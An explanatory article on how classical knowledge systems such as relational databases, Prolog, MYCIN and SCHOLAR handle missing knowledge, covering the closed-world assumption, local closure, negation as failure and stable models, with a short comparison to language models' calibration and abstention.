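# How Classical Knowledge Systems Represented the Limits of Their Knowledge, and What Language Models Can Take from Them

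## What a knowledge system stores and the ways it can fail to know

A knowledge system is a computer program that answers questions from a stored body of facts and rules, called its knowledge base. Such programs have been in use since the 1970s, and all of them eventually receive questions that their knowledge bases do not settle. Designers have to decide in advance how the program will respond. It might answer "no", return a blank, offer a guess with a confidence rating, or decline to answer. Researchers in databases, logic and artificial intelligence developed methods for each of these responses. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, work very differently but have the same problem, and they can produce a fluent answer when the right one is "I don't know".

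### Databases, Prolog and MYCIN

Relational databases keep data in tables. Edgar Codd, a mathematician at IBM, proposed the idea in 1970 in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*. The first commercial product came in 1977 from the company that later became Oracle. Many services now depend on the technology, including bank accounts and travel reservations, according to IBM's *The relational database*.

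Prolog is a programming language in which the programmer writes logical statements and the machine answers questions by searching for proofs. Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel developed it in Marseille in the summer of 1972, according to *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (Kowalski, 1988), a memoir by a logician who worked with them. Other histories, such as Apt's *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog*, give 1973, probably because there were two early versions. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel et al., 2022) dates Roussel's first system to 1972 and a much more refined one to the end of 1973.

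MYCIN was an expert system, a program that gives specialist-level advice on hard problems and can explain its advice. A team at Stanford University began work on it around 1972 to help physicians choose drugs for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its two main parts, a knowledge base and an "inference engine" that draws conclusions from it. The knowledge base grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*.

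### Facts, rules, queries and proofs

An invented timetable with four flights is enough to show how all three kinds of system work.

| Flight | From | To | Departs | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Toronto | Halifax | 08:10 | |
| 102 | Toronto | Vancouver | 09:00 | B4 |
| 205 | Vancouver | Victoria | 13:30 | A2 |
| 310 | Halifax | St. John's | 14:15 | 7 |

A fact is a statement that some relation holds between particular things, for instance that flight 102 connects Toronto and Vancouver. In a relational database the facts are the rows. Under Codd's definition no two rows are identical and their order carries no meaning. One column, or a combination of columns, serves as the primary key, whose value picks out a single row; here the flight number does that job. A Prolog programmer would write the same fact as `flight(102, toronto, vancouver).`

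A rule is a conditional statement from which the program can derive facts that nobody typed in. The logician Raymond Reiter gave an airline example: all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals. That one line, from Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, covers every such flight, including any that the airline adds later. A useful rule for the timetable is that a traveller can get from X to Z with one change if some flight goes from X to Y and another goes from Y to Z:

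`one_change(X, Z) :- flight(N, X, Y), flight(M, Y, Z).`

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and capital letters are variables, which can stand for any flight or city. (A working rule would also compare departure and arrival times.)

A query is a question in a form that the program can evaluate. The query `one_change(toronto, victoria)` has a yes-or-no answer. If a variable replaces `victoria`, the same rule produces a list of destinations, here St. John's and Victoria.

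A proof is a chain of steps that leads from stored facts and rules to the answer. Genesereth and Ginsberg (1985), in *Logic Programming*, stress the practical benefit that the machine can keep this chain and print it. In their example, a user asks whether Art is Cap's grandparent, gets "yes", and types "Why?". The program then displays the two facts it used, that Art is Bob's parent and Bob is Cap's, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Requiring a proof for every "yes" also makes a search that ends without one a definite event, so a programmer can write instructions for what should happen next.

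### Backward chaining

A program can search for a proof in two directions. In forward chaining it starts from the data and applies rules until nothing new comes out, so a timetable program would work out every possible connection whether or not anybody wanted it. Backward chaining begins with the question and looks for facts that would settle it. For the trip from Toronto to Victoria, Prolog would proceed like this:

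1. The goal `one_change(toronto, victoria)` matches the conclusion of the rule, with X as Toronto and Z as Victoria. Two smaller goals replace it: find a flight from Toronto to some city Y, and a flight from Y to Victoria.
2. The first matching row is flight 101, which makes Y Halifax.
3. The second goal is now a flight from Halifax to Victoria. No row matches.
4. The program backs up to its last choice and takes the next flight out of Toronto, flight 102. Y becomes Vancouver.
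5. Flight 205 goes from Vancouver to Victoria. Both goals have succeeded, and the proof consists of the rule and two rows.

If step 5 had also failed, no choices would have remained and the whole query would have failed. Apt gives two readings of a rule that make this procedure easy to remember. The rule can be read as a statement that the conclusion is true if the conditions are true, or as an instruction to the machine to establish the conclusion by establishing the conditions.

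MYCIN also worked backward. One of its rules was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*. To identify an organism, the program treated each condition in turn as a smaller goal, tried the relevant rules, and asked the doctor using it when those rules failed. The doctor could type "unknown". In a sample consultation that van Melle reproduces, the doctor types this when asked for the laboratory's identification, and the program goes on to ask about the stain and the shape.

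MYCIN ignored a rule if the doctor could not supply the information it needed. It also discarded a rule if one of its conditions was already known to be false. A missing answer and a negative answer could therefore both remove a rule from use, and only the program's explanations showed the difference. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program cited a rule whose condition about the organism's shape was known to be false. When a user in another session asked how it had identified an organism, it replied that the user hadn't been sure about an earlier question, and named the rule it had used instead.

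### Horn clauses

Backward chaining in Prolog depends on restricting programs to Horn clauses. A Horn clause is a set of literals joined by "or", of which at most one is positive. A literal is a basic statement, such as "flight 102 goes to Vancouver", or the negation of one. Horn clauses are named after the logician Alfred Horn, who described them in a 1951 paper (obituary, ASL newsletter, 2001).

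The rules above fit the definition, though they are written in a different form. "C if A and B" is logically the same as "not A, or not B, or C", which has one positive literal. A fact is a single positive literal. Queries fit too, because the standard proof method, which Genesereth and Ginsberg trace line by line, assumes that the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. If the goal is "A and B", its denial is "not A, or not B", which has no positive literal.

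The Horn restriction excludes any rule or fact with alternatives in its conclusion, such as "flight 101 leaves from gate B5 or gate B6". Reiter shows what happens when a database allows these. Suppose it records four people and two cities, states that everyone is in one city or the other, and gives the locations of only two people. If asked where everybody is, the system can locate those two, but for each of the others it can only answer "in one city or the other". Programmers who accept the Horn restriction can't represent this partial knowledge, but they get simpler and faster proof procedures. *Horn clauses* (Cafiero, 2025) gives this as the reason for adopting the restriction.

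They also give up the ability to derive negative conclusions, because every fact and rule in such a program has a positive conclusion. *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming* (Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens, 2017) identifies this as the source of a long research effort, because Prolog's users plainly wanted "no" as a possible answer, but their programs, read strictly, never implied it.

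### Four questions the timetable leaves open

Suppose someone asks whether there is a flight from Halifax to Vancouver, and the timetable lists none. The missing entry doesn't logically prove that there is no such flight, but most people would answer "no" because airlines publish all their flights. Reiter called the rule behind this answer the closed-world assumption, under which a system treats as false any basic statement it cannot prove from its knowledge base. The rule is sensible if the timetable is complete. If a clerk has entered only the morning's flights, the system will wrongly deny that later flights exist, and nobody can tell from the timetable's four rows whether any are missing.

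Suppose a database lists flight 101 but has no value for its gate. The flight will presumably leave from some gate, so it would be wrong to read the empty field as "no gate". Database designers mark the missing value with a null. The null doesn't show whether the airline has yet to assign a gate or someone forgot to enter it.

Suppose a program has to determine whether flight 205 is late, and its only evidence is a message from a passenger in Vancouver who thinks the aircraft hasn't arrived. This is weak evidence of a delay. If the airport's departure board then shows the flight as on time, the program has more evidence but may be no closer to an answer. A table of plain facts can't represent either situation, because it can only list the delay or omit it. MYCIN's designers faced this problem constantly, since medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so they gave each conclusion a number between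 -1 and 1, called its certainty factor.

*When does the ferry from Vancouver to Victoria sail?* The timetable has relations for flights, times and gates but none for ships, so nobody can write this question as a query without first adding to the vocabulary. A careless designer could hide this gap by having the program answer "no" whenever it finds no matching entry. The program would then report that no ferry sails, just as it reported that there was no flight from Halifax. The answer about the flight may well be right, but ferries do run between the Vancouver area and Victoria, and the lack of an entry isn't evidence against them because the timetable has no way to record ferries.

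It can be reasonable to treat different gaps in knowledge alike. Denecker and colleagues discuss a school that awards scholarships by grades and minority status, and interviews any student whose eligibility its program cannot determine. Brit belongs to a minority, but her grades are not on file. David has fair grades on file and does not belong to a minority, a combination the policy does not cover. The program sends both to an interview. This may well be enough to settle Brit's eligibility, since she can bring her grades. More information about David's grades or background would not settle his, because someone at the school has to decide what the policy should be.

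### What a language model has instead

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on a table it can search. Training automatically adjusts the weights over vast amounts of text so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next, and further training steers it towards useful answers. To reply to a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software running it selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats.

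Much of what the training text contained about Toronto or Vancouver has some effect on those probabilities. But the model doesn't store this information in rows, and nobody can print a list of its facts to find the missing one. A question about the unlisted flight therefore triggers nothing like the failed search in Prolog. The process that produces a correct departure time for a real flight can also produce a plausible one for a flight that does not exist. In many products, developers paste a timetable into the model's input or connect the model to a database. The model still composes the reply piece by piece, so it may not mention that a gate field is empty.

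Abstention and calibration describe how such a system ought to behave when it might be wrong. Abstention means declining to give an answer, such as by replying "I don't know". Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated system gives with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated system can still be unhelpful. If one flight in five runs late, a program that gives every flight a 20% chance of delay is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell a passenger whether flight 205 is more likely to be late than any other.

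A confidence threshold is the confidence below which a system abstains. If a calibrated system answers only when its confidence is at least *t*, then in the long run no more than a share 1 − *t* of its answers will be wrong, so a threshold of 0.9 allows at most one error in ten answers. Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more questions unanswered. If the system is badly calibrated, it still withholds some answers, but the threshold no longer guarantees any particular error rate. Even a well-calibrated score does not show why confidence is low. A system with a confidence of 0.4 on all four timetable questions would reply "I don't know" to each, even though one traveller only needs to check the departure board for a gate and another should ask a ferry company.

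## Deciding whether a missing fact counts as false

Under the closed-world assumption, a program answers "no" when asked about the unlisted flight from Halifax to Vancouver. Under the open-world assumption, it answers "unknown", as it does for any statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Reiter defined both assumptions in 1977 and worked out when the closed-world assumption won't make a database contradict itself.

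### Reiter's definition

The closed-world rule adds negative statements to a knowledge base. In principle there are four steps:

1. List every basic statement that the vocabulary allows, by combining each relation with every possible choice of named things.
2. Try to prove each of these statements from the knowledge base.
3. Wherever no proof exists, add the statement's negation.
4. Answer queries from the enlarged set by ordinary logic.

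If DB is the original knowledge base, the added set is N = {¬P(c) : DB does not prove P(c)}, where P is any relation and c is any choice of named things it could apply to. The answers are whatever follows from DB and N together.

Reiter's example has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. Someone asks who does not teach B. Under the open-world assumption, a program returns nobody, because the four recorded facts are all positive and don't prove that any teacher does *not* teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the program adds the negation of every fact missing from the database. The database contains four of the twelve possible teacher-student pairs, so the program adds eight negations, including that c does not teach B and that d does not teach B. It therefore returns c and d,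 as most people would.

A real system never has to write out the negations. Reiter proved that as long as the enlarged set is consistent, a program can get the same answers by proving positive statements and comparing lists. To answer who doesn't teach B, it would take the teachers who provably do, a and b, and remove them from the list of all four. The order of operations matters for some questions, such as which teachers have at least one student they don't teach. If the program removed everyone who teaches somebody, only d would remain. That would be wrong, because a doesn't teach C, and b and c each have two students they don't teach. The program has to start from the twelve possible teacher-student pairs, remove the four recorded ones, and only then drop the students' names, which leaves all four teachers.

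The second step requires a failed proof, which is more than a missing row. In another of Reiter's examples, a rule in an inventory database states that a company named Foobar supplies all widgets, but the table of suppliers has no row for Foobar. A program that checked only the table would deny that Foobar supplies a particular widget, although the database implies that it does. (Prolog's negation also relies on treating "not provable" as "not".)

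The main attraction of the closed-world rule is that designers don't have to list negative facts. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), points out that Air Canada does not fly directly from Vancouver to Moscow, or from Toronto to Bombay, and that nobody could list all such facts. Even in a toy world of a few blocks on a table, nearly all the facts are negative. A designer can leave all of these out when the program only answers questions, but the program still needs some of them to catch mistakes. If block C2 supports block C3 and a user then enters that C3 supports C2, the program can detect the error only if it has the general rule that two blocks never support each other.

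In exchange, the designer has to assume what Reiter called "total knowledge about the domain". If nobody knows whether a teaches C, the designer cannot leave the question open, because omitting the fact amounts to denying it. Reiter thought the assumption was warranted in most applications. That is plausible for airline schedules and payrolls, where an organisation creates the facts it records, but much less so for medicine or geography.

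The choice of which relation to store also affects which facts a program treats as false. *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases* (Suchenek and Sunderraman, 1990) describes a company that tracks orders for parts. If its database lists delayed orders, an order with no entry counts as punctual. If it lists punctual orders instead, an order with no entry counts as late. The paper recommends storing whichever kind is rarer, because this keeps the database small and makes the default assumption more likely to be right. If a clerk forgets to enter an order, the first design wrongly treats a late order as punctual, and the second wrongly treats a punctual order as late.

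### When the rule leads to a contradiction

Reiter found a one-line database that the closed-world rule makes inconsistent. It contains only "Pa or Pb", which could stand for "flight 101 leaves from gate B5 or gate B6". Neither Pa nor Pb follows from the database, so the rule adds both "not Pa" and "not Pb". These additions mean that the flight leaves from neither gate, which contradicts the original fact. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasons this way could then prove that flight 101 leaves from any gate.

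Horn databases avoid this problem. Reiter proved that a consistent Horn database stays consistent after the rule adds all its negations. A database in which every fact and rule has exactly one positive literal, such as the timetable with its rule for connections, is always consistent, so the theorem always applies to it.

The reason is easiest to see with models. A model of a database assigns "true" or "false" to every basic statement so that everything in the database comes out true. *Deductive database theories*, a survey by Grant and Minker (1989), presents the key result, which Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski proved in 1976. If a database is made of such facts and rules, the statements that are true in all its models form a model themselves when everything else is made false. This is the smallest model, and its true statements are exactly those that the database proves. The closed-world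 rule therefore produces a state of affairs that the database allows. A database containing only "Pa or Pb" has no smallest model. It is true if only Pa holds, if only Pb holds, or if both do. No basic statement is true in all three cases, so keeping only the shared statements would make both Pa and Pb false, which contradicts the database.

Databases outside the Horn class can also be safe. For example, if a database contains both "Pa or Pb" and the fact Pa, the rule adds only "not Pb", and the database stays consistent. Reiter knew of no exact description of the databases that remain consistent under the rule, but offered the Horn condition as one that covers a large and natural class.

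A consistent database can still be wrong. If a timetable is missing its afternoon flights, queries about them will wrongly return "no" but never produce a contradiction. Reiter's theorem therefore does not protect against this kind of error, which in most databases is more likely than a contradiction.

### Minker's generalized assumption

Minker (1982), in *On Indefinite Databases and the Closed World Assumption*, proposed a more cautious rule for databases that contain alternatives. It uses minimal models, which are models of the database in which no smaller subset of the true statements would also satisfy the database. "Pa or Pb" has two minimal models, one in which only Pa is true and one in which only Pb is. Under Minker's generalized closed-world assumption, a program adds "not A" only if A is false in every minimal model. It therefore adds neither "not Pa" nor "not Pb", but still adds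 "not Pc" for an unrelated statement Pc. For flight 101, the program can deny that the flight leaves from gate A2, while B5 and B6 both remain possible.

Grant and Minker also give an equivalent definition in terms of proofs. The program must not deny A if the database proves some statement "A or K" but can't prove K alone, where K is one or more positive alternatives joined by "or". If A is "gate B5", K is "gate B6". A Horn database has only one minimal model, so Minker's rule gives the same results as Reiter's.

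The added caution makes the program's job harder. Before it denies A, the program must try and fail to prove A, and must now also look for alternatives that include A. Grant and Minker describe the method as computationally complex.

The rule also misses some conclusions because it adds only negations of single basic statements. From "B5 or B6", it does not let a program conclude that the flight won't leave from both gates, although this is true in both minimal models. In 1987, Suchenek proposed a broader rule, under which a program asserts any statement that would not give the database new positive consequences. This rule allows "not both gates" but excludes "not B5", because "not B5" and "B5 or B6" together imply B6, which the database didn't imply before. Suchenek and Sunderraman explain that the broader rule never leads to a contradiction and captures everything that is true in all minimal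 models.

Concluding "not both" is plainly right for a flight, but Grant and Minker give the example of a supplier that is located in Washington or New York and may be in both. The broader rule would exclude that last possibility, because it always selects the smallest set of positive facts. Kong, Williams and Chen (1994), in *The indefinite closed world assumption*, saw "serious shortcomings" in Minker's rule and an extension of it, and proposed another. All these rules apply to the entire database, but the usual difficulty is that only part of it is complete.

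### Closing part of a database

Under local closure, a system treats a stated part of its knowledge base as complete and leaves the rest open. Collins, Warnock and colleagues described an early version in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (1975), two years before Reiter's paper. They worked on SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography through dialogue with a student. They argued that if a catalogue of lunar rocks lists no basaltic ones, "no" is a sensible answer to whether astronauts brought any back, but if a geography database lists no volcanoes in the United States, "I don't know" is better.

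Geography contains some closed sets, and the designers marked these in SCHOLAR's memory. For example, the set of countries on Argentina's northern border contained Paraguay and Bolivia and was marked as complete. When a user asked whether Uruguay was one of them, the program could answer "no", and it added that Uruguay lies to the northeast. SCHOLAR also stored several Chilean cities, but that list was not marked as complete, so the program could not reject São Paulo as a Chilean city just because it was missing from the list. It rejected São Paulo because the city is in Brazil.

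Collins and colleagues stress that closure depends on who is answering as well as on the subject. Most American adults know the states well enough to be sure that Moldavia isn't one of them. Few of them could rule out a small American town called Moldavia, but they could rule out a major American city of that name. Narrowing a question this way can make an open set closed for practical purposes.

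*Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* (Motro, 1986) later made the same idea precise by proposing that a database store explicit statements about which of its parts are complete. Its running example is a database of recorded music. Suppose the owner can vouch that the database includes all recordings on the CBS label and all recordings of works by French composers. A search for CBS recordings of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony then has a complete answer, because the database includes every CBS recording. If the search finds nothing, the system can tell the user that no such recording exists.

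Many queries ask for more than the owner has declared complete. If the database is complete for French and German composers and a user asks for all recordings of operas, the system can return what it has and add that the list is complete for operas by French and German composers. This is much more useful than a list alone, or a warning that the entire database may have gaps.

Checking whether one logical description falls inside another can be very slow, and in general no procedure is guaranteed to finish. Motro therefore restricted the statements to a simple form and stored them as special rows in the tables themselves. An asterisk in these rows stands for any value, so a row with "CBS" in the label column and asterisks elsewhere means that the table has every CBS recording. Motro also extended the ordinary database operations to process these rows along with the data, so they return a statement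 of completeness with each answer. The simple form makes the method less general, and someone still has to supply correct statements.

Alon Levy took up this problem in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (1996) and later patented a test that is easy to apply by hand. Under the patent, *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers* (1999), an answer counts as complete if adding rows that might be missing from the database could not change it. Suppose the timetable includes every flight out of Toronto but may lack flights from other cities. No missing row could change the list of direct flights from Toronto, so that answer is complete. But a missing flight from Vancouver to Calgary could add a destination to the list of trips from Toronto with one change. That answer is incomplete, even though every trip on it begins with a flight from the complete part of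 the timetable. Such guarantees would be useful to people like the officials in the Italian province of Bolzano who wanted to know which answers from a partly filled school database they could rely on.

A program that acts in the world can also establish closure for itself. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner for a software agent that carried out tasks on Unix computers. When the agent runs `ls -a`, which lists every file in a directory, it gets the names of the files and a guarantee that there are no others. It stores the names in its main database and the guarantee in a second, which records the areas where its information is complete. To evaluate a statement, the agent first looks in the main database. If the statement isn't there, the agent treats it as false if the second database covers it and as unknown otherwise.

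The agent's actions can invalidate these guarantees. If the agent compresses one file, it no longer has the lengths of all the files in that directory, although it still has all their names. Moving a file in can have the same effect if the agent has not measured it. Moving a file out does not invalidate either guarantee. XII updated its records after each action, on the assumption that nothing else was changing the directory without the agent's knowledge. Other people can change a directory on a shared computer, so the agent also gave its beliefs expiry dates.

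Local closure lets such an agent carry out an instruction like "protect all the files in a directory", because it can tell when it has found every file. It also lets the agent skip searches that can't find anything new. Golden and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. The airline has a complete list of its own flights, so if it reports no such fare, the agent doesn't need to call travel agents. An agent without this information would have to try them all, perhaps calling some more than once. In tests on Unix tasks, cutting out such redundant searches substantially improved the agent's performance.

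On the web, where anyone can publish another fact at any time, designers have mostly started from an open world and let authors close small parts of it. OWL, a standard language for describing things and their relations on the web, follows the open-world assumption. If an OWL file lists two children for a person, it does not follow that the person has only two, and an author who means that has to state it separately. Wikidata, the public database that volunteers maintain as a companion to Wikipedia, lets editors close a single question. An editor can enter "no value" for the children of Elizabeth I of England to record that she had none. "Unknown value" means that a value exists but is not known. If editors enter nothing, they leave open whether there is a value at all, and some database researchers have proposed a special "open" null for this case.

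### When not knowing is evidence

All these methods require a person or a reliable action to establish that a set is complete. People often say "no" without that guarantee. Collins and colleagues collected examples from conversations about geography and programmed some of the strategies people used into SCHOLAR.

The simplest strategy is to assume that a single known answer is the only one. One person, when asked whether Portuguese is the language of Mexico, said no, because Spanish is. Another said that Philadelphia isn't in New Jersey, because it is in Pennsylvania. This strategy usually works, but there is also a Philadelphia in Mississippi, and there could be one in New Jersey. Collins and colleagues suspect that people use the strategy less as they learn more, because they discover how often a question has several right answers.

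If people know of no fact that conflicts with a statement, they may use what Collins and colleagues call a lack-of-knowledge inference, reasoning that they would have known if the statement were true. Asked whether any South American country besides Venezuela had oil, one person replied "Not particularly" and said that only Venezuela was making money from it. In Collins and colleagues' reconstruction, the person remembered less important facts about the other countries but nothing about oil, which would have been important enough to remember. The person was right to hedge, because other countries in the region were earning money from oil, though less than Venezuela.

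SCHOLAR imitated this by comparing similar cases. To decide whether Guyana produced rubber, it looked at Peru and Colombia, whose entries included rubber. The case for "no" was stronger if rubber was important in those countries, and also if SCHOLAR had detailed information about Guyana's agriculture. Each condition makes it less likely that rubber was left out of Guyana's entry by accident. In *Fragments of a Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning*, Collins later classed such steps as "meta-inferences" because they depend on what people know about their own knowledge.

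Elementary probability shows how much work the condition does. Let *p* be the probability that a statement is true before anyone searches for it, and *r* the chance that the statement would be on record if it were true. If the record contains no falsehoods, then after a search finds nothing, the probability that the statement is true falls to

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

Suppose a statement has an even chance of being true, and a search of a record doesn't find it. If the record would contain the statement 95% of the time when it is true (*r* = 0.95), the probability that it is true falls to about 5%. If *r* is only 0.2, the probability falls only to 44%, so the search was of little use. The closed-world assumption in effect sets *r* to 1, which reduces the probability to zero. A system that follows the open-world assumption ignores *r* and reports "unknown" in both cases. The same arithmetic applies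 when a language model searches a set of documents and finds nothing.

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested whether people's judgments respond to these conditions. They gave 14 undergraduates short descriptions of a person and asked how likely it was that the person had had a particular experience, on a scale from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). One version gave only positive information, such as that someone had seen an oriole and a starling, and asked how likely it was that they had also seen a robin. In the other version, a niece remembered seeing an oriole and a starling but did not remember ever seeing a robin, and the students judged how likely it was that she had seen one and forgotten.

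The experiment had ten such scenarios, on subjects from farm chores to burglaries. Gentner and Collins varied how memorable the missing item was, using a wren as the less memorable bird. They also varied the person's expertise, so some students read about a niece who knew a lot about birds and others about a five-year-old who knew very little. The average ratings were as follows.

| Information given | More memorable item | Less memorable item | Both |
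|---|---|---|---|
| Similar experiences only | 2.39 | 0.12 | 1.26 |
| Similar experiences, and no memory of this one | −0.97 | −0.59 | −0.78 |

The average rating fell from "probably yes" to "probably no" when there was no memory of the item. The drop was 3.36 points for memorable items and 0.71 for the others, a statistically significant difference. When an expert had no memory of the item, the average rating was −1.46. When a novice had none, it was −0.10, close to neutral. So the students treated a missing memory as a reason to say "no" mainly when the person was an expert.

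These judgments, made by a small group of students about imaginary people, show how readily the students drew the inference, but not how often it would have been correct. A memory experiment by Brewer and Treyens, which Gentner and Collins describe, provides some evidence on that. Participants saw a room and later had to say which objects had been in it. They were most confident in rejecting absent objects that would have stood out. Their confidence had a reasonable basis, because they remembered such objects better when the room did contain them.

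The students had been told who was an expert. People judging their own knowledge usually have no such label, so in a second experiment, also with 14 students, Gentner and Collins tested whether people instead judge how well they know a subject by how many related things come to mind. If so, failing to remember a lion-sized attraction at the zoo should be stronger evidence that it isn't there for someone who remembers five other animals than for someone who remembers two.

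The result went the other way. With two related items, the absence of a memory lowered the average rating from 1.66 to 0.34. With five, the rating fell only from 1.81 to 1.18. Gentner and Collins suggest that the longer list drew attention to the positive evidence, since a person who has seen five zoo animals has probably seen a sixth. The descriptions also never mentioned expertise, so the students may not have thought about the quality of the person's memory. The experiment doesn't settle how people judge their own expertise, but it doesn't support the idea that they do it by counting related items. In a database, a row count would be a poor substitute for a statement of completeness, since a timetable could list five hundred departures from Toronto and still omit every flight of one airline.

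## Concluding "no" from a failed search for proof

Prolog can answer "no" although its programs contain no negative facts. It looks for a proof of P, and if every attempt fails, it treats "not P" as established, a rule called negation as failure. The Marseille Prolog system had the rule by 1975, according to Denecker and colleagues. Logicians then spent more than a decade working out when the rule's conclusions were justified.

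### How the search works

Negation as failure resembles Reiter's closed-world assumption but uses a different condition for treating P as false. Reiter's rule requires that no proof of P exist. No general procedure can determine that, as Apt and Bol (1994) point out in *Logic Programming and Negation*, because a search for a proof may run forever. In *Negation as Failure*, Clark (1978) instead required that the search has ended and every branch of it has failed, which a machine can observe.

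*Deductive Databases and Logic Programming* (Brass 2017) illustrates the rule with a small library program. The version below shortens the titles and replaces Prolog's negation sign with `not`.

```
book(ull89, ullman, databases).
book(llo87, lloyd, logic_programming).
borrowed(ull89).
available(Author, Title) :- book(Id, Author, Title), not borrowed(Id).
```

Suppose a reader asks which books are available.

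1. The query matches the conclusion of the rule, so Prolog has two goals: find a book, and show that nobody has borrowed it.
2. The first book is Ullman's, which makes Id `ull89`.
3. The remaining goal is negative. Prolog sets the main search aside and starts a separate one for `borrowed(ull89)`. That search finds the fact and succeeds, so the negative goal fails.
4. Prolog backs up and tries Lloyd's book, which makes Id `llo87`.
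5. A separate search for `borrowed(llo87)` finds no matching fact and no rule to try. It ends without success, so the negative goal counts as proved and Prolog returns Lloyd's book.

If a librarian then adds `borrowed(llo87)`, the program no longer includes the book in its answers. In classical logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Reasoning is called nonmonotonic when a new premise can do so.

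The direction of a rule also matters in Prolog. "A book is available if it is not on loan" and "a book is on loan if it is not available" are equivalent in classical logic. But in Brass's example, replacing the library's rule with the reversed version leaves the program with no rule for `available`. Every search for an available book then fails, so Prolog concludes that Lloyd's book is on loan.

### Clark's completion

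The conclusion in step 5 doesn't follow from the program in ordinary logic. All four lines could be true even if somebody had borrowed Lloyd's book. Clark's explanation was that programmers who write such rules mean more than they write down. The completion of a program spells out the rest. For each relation, it collects every fact and rule with that relation in the conclusion, joins their conditions with "or", and reads "if" as "if and only if". The completed library contains these statements:

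- A record is a book if and only if it is one of the two listed.
- A book is on loan if and only if it is `ull89`. In symbols, ∀x (borrowed(x) ↔ x = ull89).
- A title is available if and only if there is a book with that title and author that is not on loan.
- `ull89` and `llo87` are different things.

The last statement rules out the two labels naming the same book. Together, these statements imply by ordinary logic that Lloyd's book is not on loan, so it is available.

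Clark proved that every negative fact obtained by negation as failure follows from the completion. His proof assumes that Prolog applies negation as failure only to statements without unfilled variables. Prolog's "no" is therefore a valid deduction if the programmer meant the rules as full definitions of their relations. If the library didn't record a loan, the deduction is still valid but has a false premise.

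The completion is less helpful when rules are circular. The completion of "p if p" contains only "p if and only if p", which is true whether or not p is. The completion of "p if not p" contains "p if and only if not p", which is a contradiction. Brass points out that such a rule could go unnoticed in a large program. The completion would then imply every statement about every relation, although Prolog would still give sensible answers to queries that never use the rule.

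### Searches that loop and variables without values

Lifschitz, in *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model*, discusses a two-line program for a relation that holds in both directions. With cities in place of letters, it looks like this:

```
linked(toronto, halifax).
linked(X, Y) :- linked(Y, X).
```

To prove that Toronto is linked to Victoria, Prolog tries to prove that Victoria is linked to Toronto, which in turn requires proving that Toronto is linked to Victoria. The search loops forever, so `linked(toronto, victoria)` neither succeeds nor fails. Prolog can't conclude `not linked(toronto, victoria)` either, because that succeeds only if the search fails.

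Reiter's rule does make the link false, because no proof of it exists. A program that chains forward would reach the same answer, because it would derive the Toronto–Halifax link in both directions, find nothing more to add, and stop. Clark's completion leaves the matter open, since its statements would all hold if Toronto and Victoria were linked in both directions. A programmer may set a time limit on such searches, but treating a timeout as a failed search would be a mistake, because the program might have found a proof with more time.

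Unfilled variables cause a worse problem, since Prolog can then give a wrong answer without any sign of trouble. Apt and Bol use this example:

```
positive(X) :- not zero(X).
zero(0).
```

The query `positive(3)` gets the answer "yes" because the search for `zero(3)` fails. If the query is `positive(X)`, which asks for anything that is positive, Prolog searches for `zero(X)` and finds 0, so `not zero(X)` fails. Prolog then answers "no", as if nothing were positive. The programmer wanted something that isn't zero, but when X has no value, `not zero(X)` tests whether nothing at all is zero.

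The library program avoids this only because of the order of its conditions. If `not borrowed(Id)` came before `book(Id, Author, Title)`, a single loan would make Prolog report that no books were available. Clark's remedy was to postpone a negative goal until its variables have values. If the only goals left are negative ones whose variables still lack values, the search stops with an error, which logicians call floundering. Brass notes that most Prolog systems don't enforce Clark's rule, so programmers have to order their conditions carefully.

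### Two rules that depend on each other's failure

Suppose a dispatcher writes two rules about flight 101, where p means that it leaves from gate B5 and q that it leaves from gate B6:

```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

Prolog can't evaluate either one, because to prove p it has to fail to prove q, and the search for q leads back to p.

In the 1980s some designers banned such programs. They required programmers to arrange relations in layers, so that a rule could negate only relations from lower layers, which the system had already worked out. Programs layered this way are called stratified, and they always have a single intended model. But the ban excludes useful rules. Gelfond and Lifschitz's *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* gives the example of a two-player game in which a position is winning if a legal move leads from it to a position that is not winning for the opponent.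 This rule defines "winning" through its own negation, yet it works well for many games. If the only legal move is from position 1 to position 2, a player at position 2 has no moves, so position 2 is not winning and position 1 is. The rule no longer determines which positions are winning if there is also a move from 2 back to 1. Position 1 is then winning if 2 is not, and 2 is winning if 1 is not, the same pattern as in the dispatcher's pair.

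Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed in 1988 to test guesses. A guess is any set of basic statements, and it supposes that these statements are true and all others are false. The test deletes every rule with a condition "not A" where A is in the set, because that condition fails. It then deletes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, because they hold. The resulting rules have no negation, so they have a smallest model. If this model is the same as the guess, the guess is a stable model. Lifschitz writes in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that the philosopher Kit Fine had the same idea independently and called such a guess a "happy" hypothesis. The dispatcher's rules allow four guesses.

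| Statements guessed to be true | Rules left | What they prove | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | p; q | p and q | No |
| p | p | p | Yes |
| q | q | q | Yes |
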